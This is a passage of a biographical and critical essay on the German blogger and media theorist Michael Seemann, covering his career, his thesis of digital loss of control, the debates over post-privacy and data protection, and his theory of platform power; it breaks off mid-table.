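# Michael Seemann (mspro): his career and ideas, from digital loss of control to platform power

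## Who Michael Seemann is and how his career developed

Michael Seemann, who writes online as mspro, is a German author, blogger and media theorist. He lives in Berlin and was born in 1977, according to *Seemann, Michael*, an author page from the Spanish bookseller Pasajes. His main subject is power over information. He first asked who can still control data once it is on the internet, then what kind of power the large internet companies hold, and since 2023 he has written about the politics of artificial intelligence. For most of his career he has worked as a blogger, lecturer and consultant. His doctoral thesis appeared in 2021 as his second book, *Die Macht der Plattformen* ("The power of platforms").

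### Education, nickname and the German blog scene

Seemann studied applied cultural science in Lüneburg, at what is now Leuphana University, according to a speaker biography published by KuppingerCole, an IT analyst firm that also runs conferences. The biography gives no dates for the degree.

In his early blog post *mspro*, Seemann recalled inventing the nickname at about 14, before he had ever seen the internet. Everyone in his class was inventing graffiti tags, though most only wrote them in their exercise books. He described the choice as a kind of self-baptism by a teenager who did not want a ready-made identity. When he wrote the post, he had been open about his legal name for over a year, but seeing "Seemann" in print everywhere still felt like reading about another person.

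Around 2010, German bloggers and Twitter users formed a small public, and many of them knew each other by such nicknames. Their main gathering was re:publica, an annual conference on digital culture in Berlin. It began in 2007 as a meeting of 700 bloggers and drew 8,000 visitors to its tenth edition. In *re:publica 2012*, the Utrecht media scholar Schäfer put that year's attendance at over 4,000, with 270 speakers from 30 countries. He named the blog Spreeblick and the association Netzpolitik as organisers, and wrote that celebrity bloggers and popular Twitter users gave the event some glamour.

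### The blog ctrl+verlust

Seemann started the blog ctrl+verlust in 2010. The title combines "ctrl", the label of the control key, with the German word for loss to form *Kontrollverlust*, loss of control. Seemann uses the term for his thesis that nobody can any longer decide what data others collect, where it goes and what they can learn from it.

The blog began under the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), one of Germany's leading national newspapers, and later became independent at ctrl-verlust.net. The post about the nickname is filed in the archive there under "FAZ-Import", so the surname that so irritated him was probably his new byline at the newspaper.

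His first book, *Das Neue Spiel* ("The new game", 2014), grew out of the blog. The Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam published part of it in English as *Digital Tailspin*.

### Art projects and the post-privacy debate

In 2010 and 2011 German bloggers argued about "post-privacy", the idea that people should learn to live without privacy because they can no longer defend it. Seemann took part in the debate and chronicled it. *Kontrollverlust und Kunst*, his report on his work with artists, traces the theory to three sources: the writer Christian Heller's criticism of data protection, Seemann's own idea of loss of control, and a talk at re:publica by the American journalist Jeff Jarvis on the "German paradox" in attitudes to privacy. The uproar over Google's Street View photographs and the publications of WikiLeaks then fuelled the argument. The Pirate Party, which was struggling to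 reconcile data protection with online participation in politics, and the Spackeria, a group that opposed data protection as Germany practised it, brought the debate to a wider public. This account is Seemann's own, and it gives his blog a prominent place.

He wrote the longer version in three parts for Transprivacy, a project by the Düsseldorf artist Florian Kuhlmann. Kuhlmann had artists design posters about privacy, printed 200 copies of each and put them up around the city. Bloggers and theorists supplied texts for the project's website.

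For "Public is the new Private", Seemann and the artist Ingolf Keiner's team spent more than eight weeks preparing a house in Berlin and the story that went with it. Keiner played a man who could no longer decide what about him was private and whose data had infested the building. An actor playing a state-appointed data protection officer led visitors through the rooms. In 2012 Johannes P. Osterhoff, who had put all his own Google searches online for a year, invited several bloggers, including Seemann, to do the same during the Berlin festival transmediale.

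The project that most anticipates Seemann's later work came from Tobias Leingruber, who set up temporary offices at exhibitions and printed identity cards from people's Facebook data. He called it "Facebook Bureau" until the company's lawyers objected. Seemann discussed the idea with him early on and concluded that Facebook was taking over the certification of identity, a core task of the state, while few people adopted Germany's own electronic identity card. He proposed biometrics as an alternative, reasoning that people carry their faces and fingerprints with them, so recognition by such features could make identity independent of any central register. The proposal's weakness is that a machine recognises a face by comparing it with a stored template, so a company that stores templates of millions of people has a register again.

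### The Bundestag hearing of 2016

By 2016 the relation between platforms and the state had become Seemann's main theme. He presented it on 14 December of that year at a public hearing on platform interoperability and neutrality, held by the German Bundestag's Committee on the Digital Agenda. The transcript, *Kurzprotokoll der 78. Sitzung* (2016), lists five experts: Seemann, the law professors Jürgen Kühling and Heike Schweitzer, Clark Parsons of the Internet Economy Foundation and Mirko Boehm of the Free Software Foundation Europe. The chairman introduced Seemann as a journalist and blogger. Seemann told the members that he was a humanities scholar and that his interest was power.

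He had answered the committee's eleven questions in writing two days earlier. In *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Interoperabilität und Neutralität von Plattformen“*, Seemann (2016) treated platforms as standards, or sets of standards, that a provider offers through defined interfaces or central data processing. A standard becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Seemann preferred "network power", a term from David Singh Grewal's book of that name, because it emphasizes the pressure on others to join. The concept also complicates the usual case against monopolies, because a universal standard makes life easier for its users even though its owner can dictate prices, exploit their dependence and block competitors.

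He distinguished platforms by the way somebody sets and runs the standard:

| Type | How it works | His examples | What he advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol platform | Many parties apply an agreed open standard | Email, the World Wide Web | Little beyond rules such as net neutrality |
| Service platform | One company processes all data centrally | Facebook, WhatsApp, Uber | The focus of attention |
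| Interface platform | A company sells hardware or software that others connect to | Apple, Microsoft, Intel | Existing regulation should suffice |

Service platforms worried him most because their operators control everything that happens in the network. They can aim advertising at particular groups and block individual users or whole kinds of use.

The committee wanted to know whether the law should require platforms to be interoperable, so that outside systems can work with them. Seemann supported the goal but distrusted a legal requirement as the way to reach it. He argued that a standard has an intrinsic benefit, its technical quality, and an extrinsic one, the people whom users can reach through it. Outdated standards survive because a new one has to offer more than both benefits combined. Apple had got rid of several by deliberately breaking compatibility, for instance by dropping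 disk drives from its laptops and the headphone socket from its phones. A general interoperability requirement would forbid such breaks and keep the existing technology in place.

He was even more sceptical about requiring platforms to be neutral, meaning that they treat all users and their communication alike. Outsiders can hardly check whether a platform complies, and the duty could stop it from acting against abuse. He thought the demand made no sense for algorithms that sort and select, since every ranking follows somebody's values. He suggested letting other companies offer their own news feeds on top of Facebook's data, so that users could compare the results and pick the feed that served them best.

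These answers are hard to reconcile. The same document that warns against mandatory interoperability also considers legally requiring platforms to open their data to outside providers, which is a form of mandatory interoperability. The two positions can be defended together, because a right of access to data need not fix every technical detail. But an outside provider can build a news feed only on a reasonably stable interface, and keeping it stable would bring back some of the rigidity he feared.

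His broader objection to regulation was what he called the "regulation paradox". When a state orders platforms to enforce its rules, he argued, it often gives them quasi-governmental powers and makes their position more legitimate, even though it believes it is taming them. He did not conclude that regulation always fails. Platforms treat a country above all as a market, so the European Union can get its way more easily than Germany, and Germany more easily than a small emerging economy.

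In his opening statement, Seemann described this as a contrast between two kinds of collective decision. A state makes sovereign decisions for everybody, while a platform is the sum of many individual decisions to adopt the same standard and crosses national borders. His greatest fear was that the state would come to depend on platforms. He said it was still acting as referee in a game whose players had long outgrown it, and that it should put down the whistle and join in.

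He proposed that the state ally with the open-source community, the programmers who publish their code for others to use and change. The state could fund their projects, use their software in every public office, and relax copyright rules that criminalize people who build compatible products. He cited as precedents the operating system Linux and the browser Firefox, which he thought had forced commercial rivals to open up. These examples show that open software can put pressure on dominant companies, but they leave open whether a state can bring such software about, because both grew largely without the government alliance he recommended.

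Petra Sitte of the Left Party asked how working with the platforms would differ from regulating them. Seemann answered with the example of the Bundestag, which had already been hacked. He said the safest response might be to give every member a Chromebook, a simple Google laptop that keeps its data on the company's servers. That would solve most of the security problem but make parliament dependent on Google, so he wanted the state to build its own skills. Sitte also asked about fake news, on which Seemann published a study soon afterwards. He opposed criminal penalties because he believed that a democracy must allow people to lie and that the line between lies and truth is itself open to dispute. But he expected Facebook to limit the reach of false stories, because its algorithm amplified them whenever users approved of them.

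The two law professors were as cautious as Seemann about compulsory interoperability, but for different reasons. Kühling, a member of the Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government on competition, pointed out that people can simply keep several messaging apps on one phone. He thought competition law was largely adequate but enforced too slowly. Schweitzer warned that forcing direct competitors to interoperate would make their products more alike. Parsons disagreed, arguing that platforms would not guarantee access unless obliged to. Boehm welcomed Seemann's plea for open source but saw interoperability as a task for regulators, since the technical problem was mostly solved. Seemann differed from the others in seeing platforms as rivals to the state, whereas the lawyers were discussing markets.

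### Press work, podcasts and later posts

Two years later he applied the same scepticism to the blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central operator. In *The Central Fate of the Blockchain*, Seemann (2018) used the history of the internet to predict what would become of the blockchain's promise of decentralisation. The German edition of the magazine Technology Review printed the essay in issue 10/2018, and he put a longer English version on his blog. He began with John Gilmore's 1990s slogan that the internet treats censorship as damage and routes around it, and contrasted it with the dominance of Google, Amazon and Facebook. He had already given part of the explanation in his answers to the Bundestag, where he observed that protocol platforms are hard to control and therefore hard to make money from.

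Pasajes also describes him as a contributor to several German media outlets, without naming them. He appears on podcasts too. In *Gast mit Meinung*, Seemann announced a two-and-a-half-hour conversation with the host Moritz Flink, a trained physicist with his own theories about capitalism and society. The two tried out their favourite theses on each other.

He took up his institutional posts after the hearing. Since 2017 he has sat on the supervisory board of the Grimme research college, a media research institute at the University of Cologne. Biographies from KuppingerCole and Universität Hamburg (2020) both give that date. The Hamburg biography is the only source for the report that he founded the Otherwise Network in 2018, with what it calls like-minded people, and joined the network's board of directors.

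The Hamburg residency is better documented, since the university's centre for advanced studies "Futures of Sustainability" announced Seemann as its writer in residence on 2 November 2020. He gave an online lecture there on platform sovereignty during the Covid pandemic and was finishing *Die Macht der Plattformen*, which the publisher Ch. Links had scheduled for March 2021.

The Goethe-Institut's *Michael Seemann*, a more recent author page from Germany's cultural institute, describes him as a cultural and media scholar. It also mentions the weekly newsletter on politics and technology that he publishes at mspr0.de, his old nickname with a zero in place of the last letter. The newsletter, Krasse Links, has had at least 83 issues.

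## The thesis of digital loss of control and its later revision

Seemann traces his thesis to an article he wrote in 2008 about the dangers of Twitter. He was working as a web programmer and knew what databases could do. One user marked the end of each working day with the hashtag #Feierabend ("closing time"). Another sent birthday greetings under his own hashtag, which created a public calendar of other people's birthdays. Neither man was revealing a secret, but a search for #Feierabend would have produced a record of the first man's working hours, and a date of birth helps to identify people who want to stay anonymous.

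Seemann developed the idea on his blog. At first he saw the loss of control as an occasional mishap affecting individuals. In 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed how much of the world's communication the American and British intelligence agencies NSA and GCHQ were recording, and Seemann decided that he had underestimated the scope of the problem. *Das Neue Spiel* (Seemann, 2014) sets out a general theory of the loss of control in its first half and rules for living with that loss in its second.

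In Seemann's theory, to control something is to expect it to behave a certain way, receive information about how it does behave, and intervene to close the gap. People lose control when their expectations rest on false assumptions, so that methods that used to work achieve nothing or make matters worse. Nobody could ever take back information once it was out, and Seemann's older example of lost control is the printing press, which ended the Church's hold over which doctrines circulated. In his view, digital technology has made such failed expectations general. Oddly, his definition of control implies that someone who expects no privacy has no control to lose, and much of the book's advice amounts to lowering expectations in this way.

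### Capture, copying and analysis

Seemann names three "drivers" of the loss of control, one of which is the spread of sensors. Phones report their position so that the network can put calls through, smart meters register when someone is at home, and cameras write the time and often the place into every photograph. This weakens the simplest protection, keeping quiet or staying offline, because people cannot withhold data they do not know a device is collecting. Such data exposed even John McAfee, who had made his name in computer security. While he was on the run in 2012, VICE magazine published a picture of him with its reporters, and the position stored in the file showed that he was in Guatemala.

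To explain why the recording will go on, Seemann combines Alan Turing's 1936 design for a machine that can imitate any other computing machine with Gordon Moore's observation that chips double in performance about every two years. He infers that whatever can be computed will be computed. This does not follow, because although cheap computing makes it possible to record almost everything, a company or an agency still has to decide to do so, and a law can forbid it. The chapter also contains mathematical errors. It gives the smallest prime number as 3 instead of 2, and calls the question of the largest prime undecidable, although Euclid proved that there is none.

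The second driver is copying. To add two numbers, a processor copies them from memory into its registers, adds them and copies the result back. A browser copies a page to display it, and servers pass an email along by copying it. The internet cuts each file into packets and sends them separately from one computer to the next, with no central point that could stop them all. Storage has also become almost free. A gigabyte cost about 300,000 dollars in 1981 and about one cent when the book appeared. Deleting a file or restricting access to it therefore protects much less than it used to. In 2003 Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for 50 million dollars because her house appeared in one of his 12,000 pictures of the Californian coast. The lawsuit made people curious, and they posted the picture on thousands of websites.

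Seemann considers the third driver, analysis, decisive. Users of early databases had to follow the designer's categories. In 1970 the mathematician Ted Codd proposed storing data in loosely connected tables, which users could search without knowing how the machine organised them. This allowed queries that nobody had foreseen when the data was entered. What a record reveals therefore depends on later queries and on the other records it is combined with. This undermines informed consent, because people cannot know what they are agreeing to disclose. It also undermines anonymisation. Researchers at MIT identified phone owners in anonymised location data with 95 percent accuracy from only four data points each.

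The book follows the WikiLeaks disclosures through all three steps. On 12 July 2007 the crew of an American helicopter in Baghdad mistook camera equipment for weapons and fired on a group of people, killing two Reuters employees. The army had put a camera in the helicopter so that commanders could watch their own soldiers. WikiLeaks published the recording in April 2010, and it became evidence against the army.

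The next point was that copying had become easier. During the Vietnam War, Daniel Ellsberg spent weeks photocopying the 47 volumes of the Pentagon Papers. The soldier Chelsea Manning burned hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents onto a DVD and labelled it "Lady Gaga". When WikiLeaks lost its web address because of American pressure, supporters put 750 complete copies of its server online within two days, and the number later rose to 1,426.

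Newspapers working with WikiLeaks had removed the names of informants and dissidents before publishing. But an encrypted file with the unedited documents was in a hidden folder on the server, and therefore on all copies of it. In 2011 the British journalist David Leigh printed the file's password in a book, believing that it no longer worked. The file and the password were each harmless alone, but hackers found the file and tried the password on it.

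This last step needed no clever analysis, so another of the book's cases illustrates the third driver better. David Petraeus, the head of the CIA, and his biographer Paula Broadwell carried on an affair through an anonymous email account, which she opened only from public connections. The FBI identified the hotels among those connections. Each hotel's guest list was harmless by itself, but the FBI found her name by comparing the lists for the relevant nights.

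### Why data protection and copyright cannot restore control

German data protection rests on a 1983 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination". People may decide who has access to their data and how others use the data. According to Seemann, this presupposes that they know which data about them exist and what can be learned from them. Sensors leave people unable to know which data exist, and analysis leaves them unable to know what the data can reveal. Copying makes it impossible to keep track of who has access.

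His case against copyright is economic. Property makes sense for a cup because two people cannot use it at once, but a song file is "non-rival", meaning that the person who passes it on still has it. An extra copy costs almost nothing, and he follows the economist Yochai Benkler in arguing that any price above that cost shuts people out for no good reason. Enforcement also fails. The file-sharing service Napster had 20 million users in March 2000, and after a court stopped it in February 2001, they moved to Kazaa, eDonkey and BitTorrent.

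The usual objection is that somebody has to pay for making the first copy. Benkler replies that artists also benefit from cheap culture because they learn from other people's work. They do, but this benefit does not cover production costs such as a recording studio.

In *Digital Tailspin*, Seemann (2015) adds that such laws backfire. If a court can hold a website liable for what its users post, the operator has to monitor users and delete material when in doubt, which makes it a kind of police. Data protection rules give the same operator a reason to shut out competitors. In both cases, control passes to large platforms rather than back to the people the laws were meant to protect.

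### How the book came out, and its ten rules

Seemann thought it inconsistent to publish such an argument on ordinary terms. He asked readers to pay in advance, aiming for 8,000 euros, and raised more than 20,000. It was the third most successful crowdfunding campaign for a German-language book up to then. He and the copyright platform iRights devised the "Do What the Fuck You Want to Public Digital License", which lets anyone do anything with the digital text. Normal copyright still covers the printed book, so his publisher, orange-press, could sell it in the usual way. The model works best for someone who already has readers, as he did after several years of blogging.

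The campaign also paid for the English version. *Digital Tailspin*, translated by Anwen Roberts, is an updated excerpt from the second half of the book. It condenses the theory into a short introduction and then gives the rules, each with a proposition and a set of strategies. Programmers count from zero, and so do the rules:

| Rule | In brief |
|---|---|
| 0. Everything stays different | Unlearn old certainties before judging what is new. |
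| 1. You can't fight Kontrollverlust | A plan that depends on controlling information is no plan. |
| 2. Surveillance is part of the game | Surveillance will grow, so reduce the harm it does. |
| 3. Knowing is asking the right questions | How people retrieve information matters more than who stores it. |
| 4. Organization and conflict for free | Strangers can join forces cheaply, and attack each other just as cheaply. |
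| 5. You are the freedom of the other | What you share widens what other people can do. |
| 6. Platform control is power | Users need a say in the services they depend on. |
| 7. The state is part of the problem, not of the solution | Governments have their own interests in controlling the net. |
| 8. Data control creates hegemony | Attempts to contain data strengthen the platforms. |
| 9. And the final boss is… us! | The last opponent is people themselves. |

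In Rule 1, Seemann borrows from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about unpredictable events. Taleb calls a system fragile if shocks damage it, robust if it withstands them and "antifragile" if it gains from them. Seemann applies this to secrets. A business that lives on scarce copies is fragile, whereas a book that readers have paid for in advance loses nothing when people share the file. A society that tolerates different ways of life is more robust than one in which gay people have to hide. Open-source software is antifragile, because each new user may improve it. The advice suits people who want attention, but it is less help to someone whose employer learns of their illness. For such cases, Seemann can only hope for a more tolerant society.

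Rule 2 separates observation from surveillance. People park illegally in front of passers-by but not in front of a police officer, because only the officer can fine them. Seemann concludes that observation restricts freedom only when the observer can punish. He therefore argues that activists should fight unjust punishment, such as racist police checks and harsh border regimes, before they defend privacy. He also recommends watching the authorities in return. When police officers beat a demonstrator in Berlin in 2009, their superiors denied it until several videos proved the assault.

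Seemann's argument assumes that power exists before anyone starts to watch, but one of his own examples contradicts this. J. Edgar Hoover, the first director of the FBI, collected files on American politicians and became untouchable because he could blackmail them. Much of his power came from the files, so limiting what he could collect would have limited that power.

### Filter sovereignty

Seemann's positive proposal is filter sovereignty, the idea that power over information passes from the sender to the receiver. Newspaper editors used to decide what belonged together on a page, but readers can now put together their own selection by following particular people or searching by topic. Seemann was already discussing the idea in 2011, when he named it in the title of the third part of his history of the post-privacy debate.

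Seemann describes filter sovereignty as a right with two sides, the positive freedom to search all available sources with one's own questions and the negative freedom to shut out what one does not want to see. He models both on Article 5 of the German constitution, which protects access to information and, as he reads it, also protects people from information they cannot escape. Filter sovereignty also brings a duty for people who publish to delete as little as possible, since nobody can foresee what others will ask. He cites a librarian in Kiel who, in the early 1900s, refused an order to throw out supposedly worthless books because any book might one day serve as a historical document.

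The American activist Eli Pariser warned in 2011 that personalised services enclose people in "filter bubbles", where they meet only opinions they share. Seemann answered that the old mass media had been a filter bubble too, and that a democracy has no obvious claim to its citizens' attention. He added that people who share an interest in robots may disagree about the environment, so a well-chosen set of contacts would broaden almost anyone's horizons. He conceded to Pariser that Facebook's selection, which users can hardly see or influence, does not express their own choice the way a Twitter feed they assemble themselves does.

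Filter sovereignty cannot replace data protection because they protect different people. Filter sovereignty lets a reader ignore a malicious post but does not protect the person the post is about, whose employer may find it by searching for her name.

### Post-privacy and the case for data protection

In the German dispute over post-privacy, Seemann's closest ally was Christian Heller, who argued that the private sphere had long hidden the oppression of women, and that the gay rights movement had made progress by making personal matters public. Heller recorded his daily routine and finances in a wiki that anyone could read. Seemann treated this mainly as an exercise in stoicism, reasoning that people who assume everything is public make plans that survive exposure. He still recommended encrypting messages so that only sender and recipient can read them, though he thought the method too demanding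 for most people.

Seemann took Snowden's disclosures as proof that privacy defences had failed, though they could also be read as proof that privacy needed better ones. He also pointed to the public's indifference. In the German election a few months later, Chancellor Angela Merkel's CDU gained votes despite its weak response to the disclosures, and the Pirate Party won about 2 percent. He also cites an experiment in which two online shops sold the same DVDs, but one asked for less personal data. When that shop charged one euro more, almost everyone bought from the other, and even at equal prices only half chose it.

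Bayram (2015), in a review also titled *Digital Tailspin*, called the book timely because the American Patriot Act was coming up for renewal, and found the book's ethics of a post-privacy internet convincing. Rasch (2015) relayed this praise in *Review of Digital Tailspin*, but she was hardly neutral, as she was an editor of the series in which the book appeared.

Defenders of data protection can reply, with good reason, that law can limit mass data collection because governments and companies choose to do it, even though technology makes it possible. The shop experiment suggests that customers will not secure privacy by themselves, which is a reason for having a law and does not refute the defenders' argument.

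Seemann's books contain evidence for this view. After the uproar over Street View, Google let German residents blur their houses, and so many did that he calls the German version practically unusable. More than 34,000 people joined a successful constitutional complaint against a law that made telephone and internet companies store connection data. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down the directive behind such laws. Seemann writes that technology only sets the range of options, which politics can shape.

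He answers that the state cannot protect people from surveillance it takes part in. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, may record up to 20 percent of the traffic at the Frankfurt internet exchange, the largest in the world, and it trades data with the NSA. German email providers that advertised their security in 2013 still had to give the authorities access to their servers. He therefore expected nothing from a review of Safe Harbor, the agreement under which companies sent Europeans' data to the United States.

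In October 2015 the European Court of Justice annulled Safe Harbor in a case brought by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, whose legal approach Seemann had considered unpromising in the long run. But a successor agreement followed within a year, and data transfers continued. The ruling showed that law can force governments and large companies to change, though it did not give anyone control over copies that already existed.

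The disagreement is about how much protection is worth having. Seemann argues, probably correctly, that nobody can fence in the internet completely and for good, but data protection can be useful without being complete. A law that stops an insurer from using leaked health records helps the patient even if the records stay online.

### The study of false news

The hardest test of filter sovereignty came in 2017, when Seemann and the data journalist Michael Kreil examined how false news spread on Twitter. write2kill.in's *Digital tribalism* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that a distinct group, set apart from the rest of the network, spread the right-wing false stories. Its members encountered corrections but held on to their beliefs. The separation between the groups did more to contain the false stories than to block corrections. These findings contradict Pariser's explanation, popular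 in 2017, that people believed false stories because their filter bubbles kept corrections out.

Seemann and Kreil attributed this to group loyalty. In their account, people who share false stories are neither stupid nor uneducated. They share a story because it marks them as members of the group, and they judge it by whether it fits what the group believes. The American journalist David Roberts had called this "tribal epistemology", and Seemann and Kreil named its online form "digital tribalism". They saw it in many of the far-right and anti-liberal movements that had succeeded since 2016.

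Twitter data can show whether the group is separate, by recording who shared a story and whether the same accounts also shared the correction, but not whether members shared it out of loyalty, out of conviction or to annoy opponents. The study found no evidence for the claim that the left behaves in the same way, and write2kill.in lists this as a question for further research.

The result supports one half of Seemann's earlier answer to Pariser. If corrections reach people and they reject them, filters are not the main problem, and showing everyone a wider range of opinions will not solve it. In 2016 he had told the Bundestag that Facebook's algorithm was to blame for amplifying whatever users approved of. The study shifts the emphasis to why users approve of that content.

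The other half of his answer, filter sovereignty, holds up less well. It assumed that individuals would choose sources according to their own interests and learn something new along the way. The people in the study had that freedom but, in Seemann and Kreil's interpretation, used it to show which side they were on. Seemann had partly anticipated this. Under rule 4, he warned that racists and conspiracy theorists could use the same tools as feminists to find each other, and that they were building closed worlds in which established facts no longer counted. But he treated this as a conflict between groups, and his remedy was better tools for blocking abuse. Such tools can protect the targets of a hate campaign, but they cannot change the minds of people who have already seen the correction and rejected it.

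## The theory of platform power

Filter sovereignty left individual readers to choose their information. In *Die Macht der Plattformen*, Seemann (2021) turned to the structures that arrange such choices in advance. He argues that the big internet companies owe their money, market share, data and political influence largely to one underlying power, which he calls platform power. It combines network power, which draws people in, with control over what they can do once they join.

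Ch. Links published the book in May 2021. Seemann also earned his doctorate from the University of Tübingen with it, under the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen, who had encouraged him to start writing. It does not read like a thesis, and opens with Seemann as a student in the spring of 2000, waiting for a stranger called RobDragon963_ to come online so he can finish downloading a DJ set. Seemann offers the e-book on his website under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and share the text if they credit him, but not distribute altered versions. His first book had a less strict licence.

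The stranger was using Napster, which Shawn Fanning had launched in June 1999. Seemann returns to Napster throughout the book because it already had the structure of today's platforms.

### What a platform is

Seemann starts from the work of Nick Srnicek, a theorist of the digital economy, who defines platforms as digital infrastructures that enable two or more groups to interact. But people can interact anywhere, so a platform's real service must be to help them choose whom or what to interact with. Schools and prisons also arrange who meets whom, but for a set purpose and with predictable results. Apple, by contrast, cannot know which programs people will write for the iPhone.

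Platforms prepare such unplanned choices in two ways, both of which Seemann calls "preselection". A standard settles how people can connect. Every Uber driver, for instance, appears with the same details, such as location and availability. An algorithm then narrows down whom they can connect with, by showing only the drivers nearby. A protocol that nobody uses is not yet a platform, because people must also expect the preselection to be there and rely on it. A platform is therefore an expected preselection of possible connections that makes unplanned actual connections more likely.

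Napster fits this well. The program listed the music files on each user's hard disk and sent the list to a central server. Anyone could search the combined lists, which were the possible connections. Clicking on a file made an actual connection by starting a download directly from another user's computer.

The definition also covers languages, power sockets, A4 paper and Greenwich time. Seemann accepts this because he thinks definitions need to be useful rather than correct. But the definition depends heavily on the word "unplanned". Pupils also form unplanned friendships at school, so schools and platforms differ only in degree.

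He keeps the three kinds of platform he described to the Bundestag in 2016, but now distinguishes them by the control they allow. "Level I" control covers possible connections, for example who may join and which interfaces exist, while "Level II" control covers actual connections as they happen.

An interface platform has only level I control. Thomas Edison held the patent on his light bulb and banned its use with his rival's alternating current, but he could not stop a customer who ignored the ban. A protocol platform such as the web gives nobody much control at either level, so it usually has no business model of its own. A service platform has control at both levels and can charge fees, sell subscriptions or show advertising.

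Platform owners can lose this control. IBM opened the interfaces of its personal computer to outside programmers, and the software they wrote made the machine a success. Within a year Compaq had legally copied the crucial interface. One team of engineers described how it behaved, and another team, which had never seen the original, rebuilt it from the description. The platform survived, but IBM became one supplier among many, while Microsoft earned a licence fee on almost every computer sold.

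### How platforms make coordination possible

When Baltimore burned in February 1904, fire brigades came to help from Philadelphia, New York and Washington. Their hoses did not fit the local hydrants, and more than 1,500 buildings were destroyed. Seemann uses the fire to show that coordination takes a lot of effort and is unlikely. Coordination is also paradoxical, because people need a shared standard to coordinate but have to coordinate to get one.

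His first answer is expectation. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he imagines two beings who meet without a shared language or customs. Both will remember whatever one of them happens to do, and at their next meeting each will expect the other to expect it again. An accident can become a rule in this way, as it did with railway gauge. Around 1825, English railway builders based the width of their track on that of ordinary carriages. Train makers then built for that track, and other countries laid the same track so they could use the trains. The gauge of 1,435 millimetres is still standard.

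Coercion and hierarchy can also stabilise expectations. Philips and Sony imposed a sampling rate of 44.1 kilohertz on the compact disc, although Philips's own record company wanted a higher one. Seemann illustrates coercion with the prisoner's dilemma. Two bank robbers each serve five years if both keep silent. If only one talks, she serves one year and her partner ten. If both talk, both serve ten. The Mafia solves this problem by killing those who talk.

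The prisoner's dilemma differs from the problem in Baltimore. A robber gains four years of freedom by betraying a silent partner, but a fire brigade gains nothing by abandoning a hose that fits everywhere. Common standards can therefore last without threats, which makes network power possible. Seemann blurs this difference when he presents the dilemma as the classic coordination problem.

The second stage is generativity, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for a system's capacity to produce things its makers did not foresee. For example, the MP3 format shrank music files to about a tenth of their size. Users could spread it themselves, without anyone mandating it, because personal computers ran any program and the internet carried any data.

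The internet's protocols work in layers. One finds the destination, another checks that all the data has arrived, and programs such as browsers rely on both. Seemann concludes that infrastructure consists of coordination problems that people have already solved. Fanning could write Napster only because home computers, internet connections, digital music and MP3 already existed.

Automation is the third stage. The first telephones in a town often shared one line, and everyone who picked up joined the same conversation. From 1878 operators in New Haven connected callers individually, and an automatic switch later replaced them. Each switch had 100 contacts, so three in a row could reach a million numbers (100 × 100 × 100). Every digit the caller dialled cut the remaining possibilities to a tenth, from a million to 100,000 and so on, until one line was left.

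A database search narrows the options in a similar way, except that users can combine the criteria freely. Seemann had already based his thesis of the loss of control on this freedom. Here he argues that it also gives control to whoever runs the database, because the operator carries out everyone's searches. He sees machine learning as a further step in this development, since it finds patterns within patterns.

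### From network effects to network power

Around 1980 Robert Metcalfe, who had helped invent the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, wondered why companies would not buy his networks of three devices. He realised that they were too small. Each of *n* users can connect with *n* − 1 others, but multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Doubling the number of users from ten to twenty therefore raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

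Suppose each pair of users is worth one euro and each user's equipment costs five. Ten users would then spend 50 euros on a network worth 45. Eleven would break even at 55, and twenty would spend 100 euros on a network worth 190. This growth is quadratic, since doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Seemann also describes it as quadratic, although at one point he calls it exponential.

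In the 1990s many investors concluded that a start-up only had to grow fast. The crash that followed had destroyed about five trillion dollars in company value by 2002. Seemann blames it partly on a crude understanding of network effects, and the count of pairs shows what was missing:

- **Different users want different things.** If ten of the twenty are Uber drivers and ten are passengers, only 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 pairs can produce a ride. Each group joins because of the other. In the contest between video formats, JVC offered to make VHS recorders and cassettes for its competitors, which got the supply side going, while Sony left the risk to the companies that licensed Betamax.
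- **Some connections do harm.** Napster's chat filled with racist and sexist abuse as it grew, and people left. One abusive user can cost a service more than many friendly ones bring in.
- **Most connections hardly matter.** If each of the twenty cares about only four friends, at most 40 pairs count. The restaurant booking service OpenTable survived the crash partly because it won over popular restaurants in a few cities before moving on to the next.
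- **People also come for things.** If a single programmer had written every app for the iPhone, the phone would be just as useful to its owner. Napster could meet almost any request once it had about 10,000 users. After that, new members mostly brought copies of songs it already had, although the number of pairs kept rising.

Seemann turns this economic effect into a theory of power by drawing on Grewal's *Network Power* (2008), a book about globalisation rather than the internet. He had already used the book in his answers to the Bundestag, and now adds its three thresholds. A standard is visible once people know of it, unavoidable once refusing it puts them at a disadvantage, and universal once they no longer notice it. People feel the power mainly at the middle threshold, which WhatsApp had reached for many Germans.

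People are free to refuse WhatsApp, but those who do may lose touch with their friends. Seemann explains this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti. Daisy may leave her desert city but would die outside it, so she is free but does not stay voluntarily. Wendy may not leave her fenced city but has no wish to, so she stays voluntarily even though she is not free. Network power puts people in Daisy's position. It also works unequally, since early users influence everyone after them and latecomers find the choice of platform already made.

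The comparison makes the pressure look stronger than it usually is. Refusing WhatsApp is inconvenient but not fatal. People can also join a second service without giving up the first, as Jürgen Kühling had pointed out at the Bundestag hearing. Network power is strongest where using two services at once is difficult, as with two railway gauges, and weakest where people only need to install another app.

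Seemann connects Grewal with the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci and the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Gramsci used "hegemony" for rule that works because its assumptions pass as common sense, and Seemann finds the same quality in standards that have become universal. He takes from Deleuze the idea that modern control addresses the "dividual", the traits a person shares with others, such as age, taste in food or route through the city. For Napster, for example, it mattered only that users had music, not who they were. The idea describes targeted advertising well, but it fits bans less well, because a ban is directed at a particular person, and bans are an important part of Seemann's own account of control.

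### Two levels of control

Network power alone does not make anyone a ruler. English has plenty of it and no owner. Conversely, strict rules on a platform that nobody uses affect nobody. Seemann therefore adds control regimes, the ways in which an operator can steer what happens on a platform. He names six:

| Level | Regime | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
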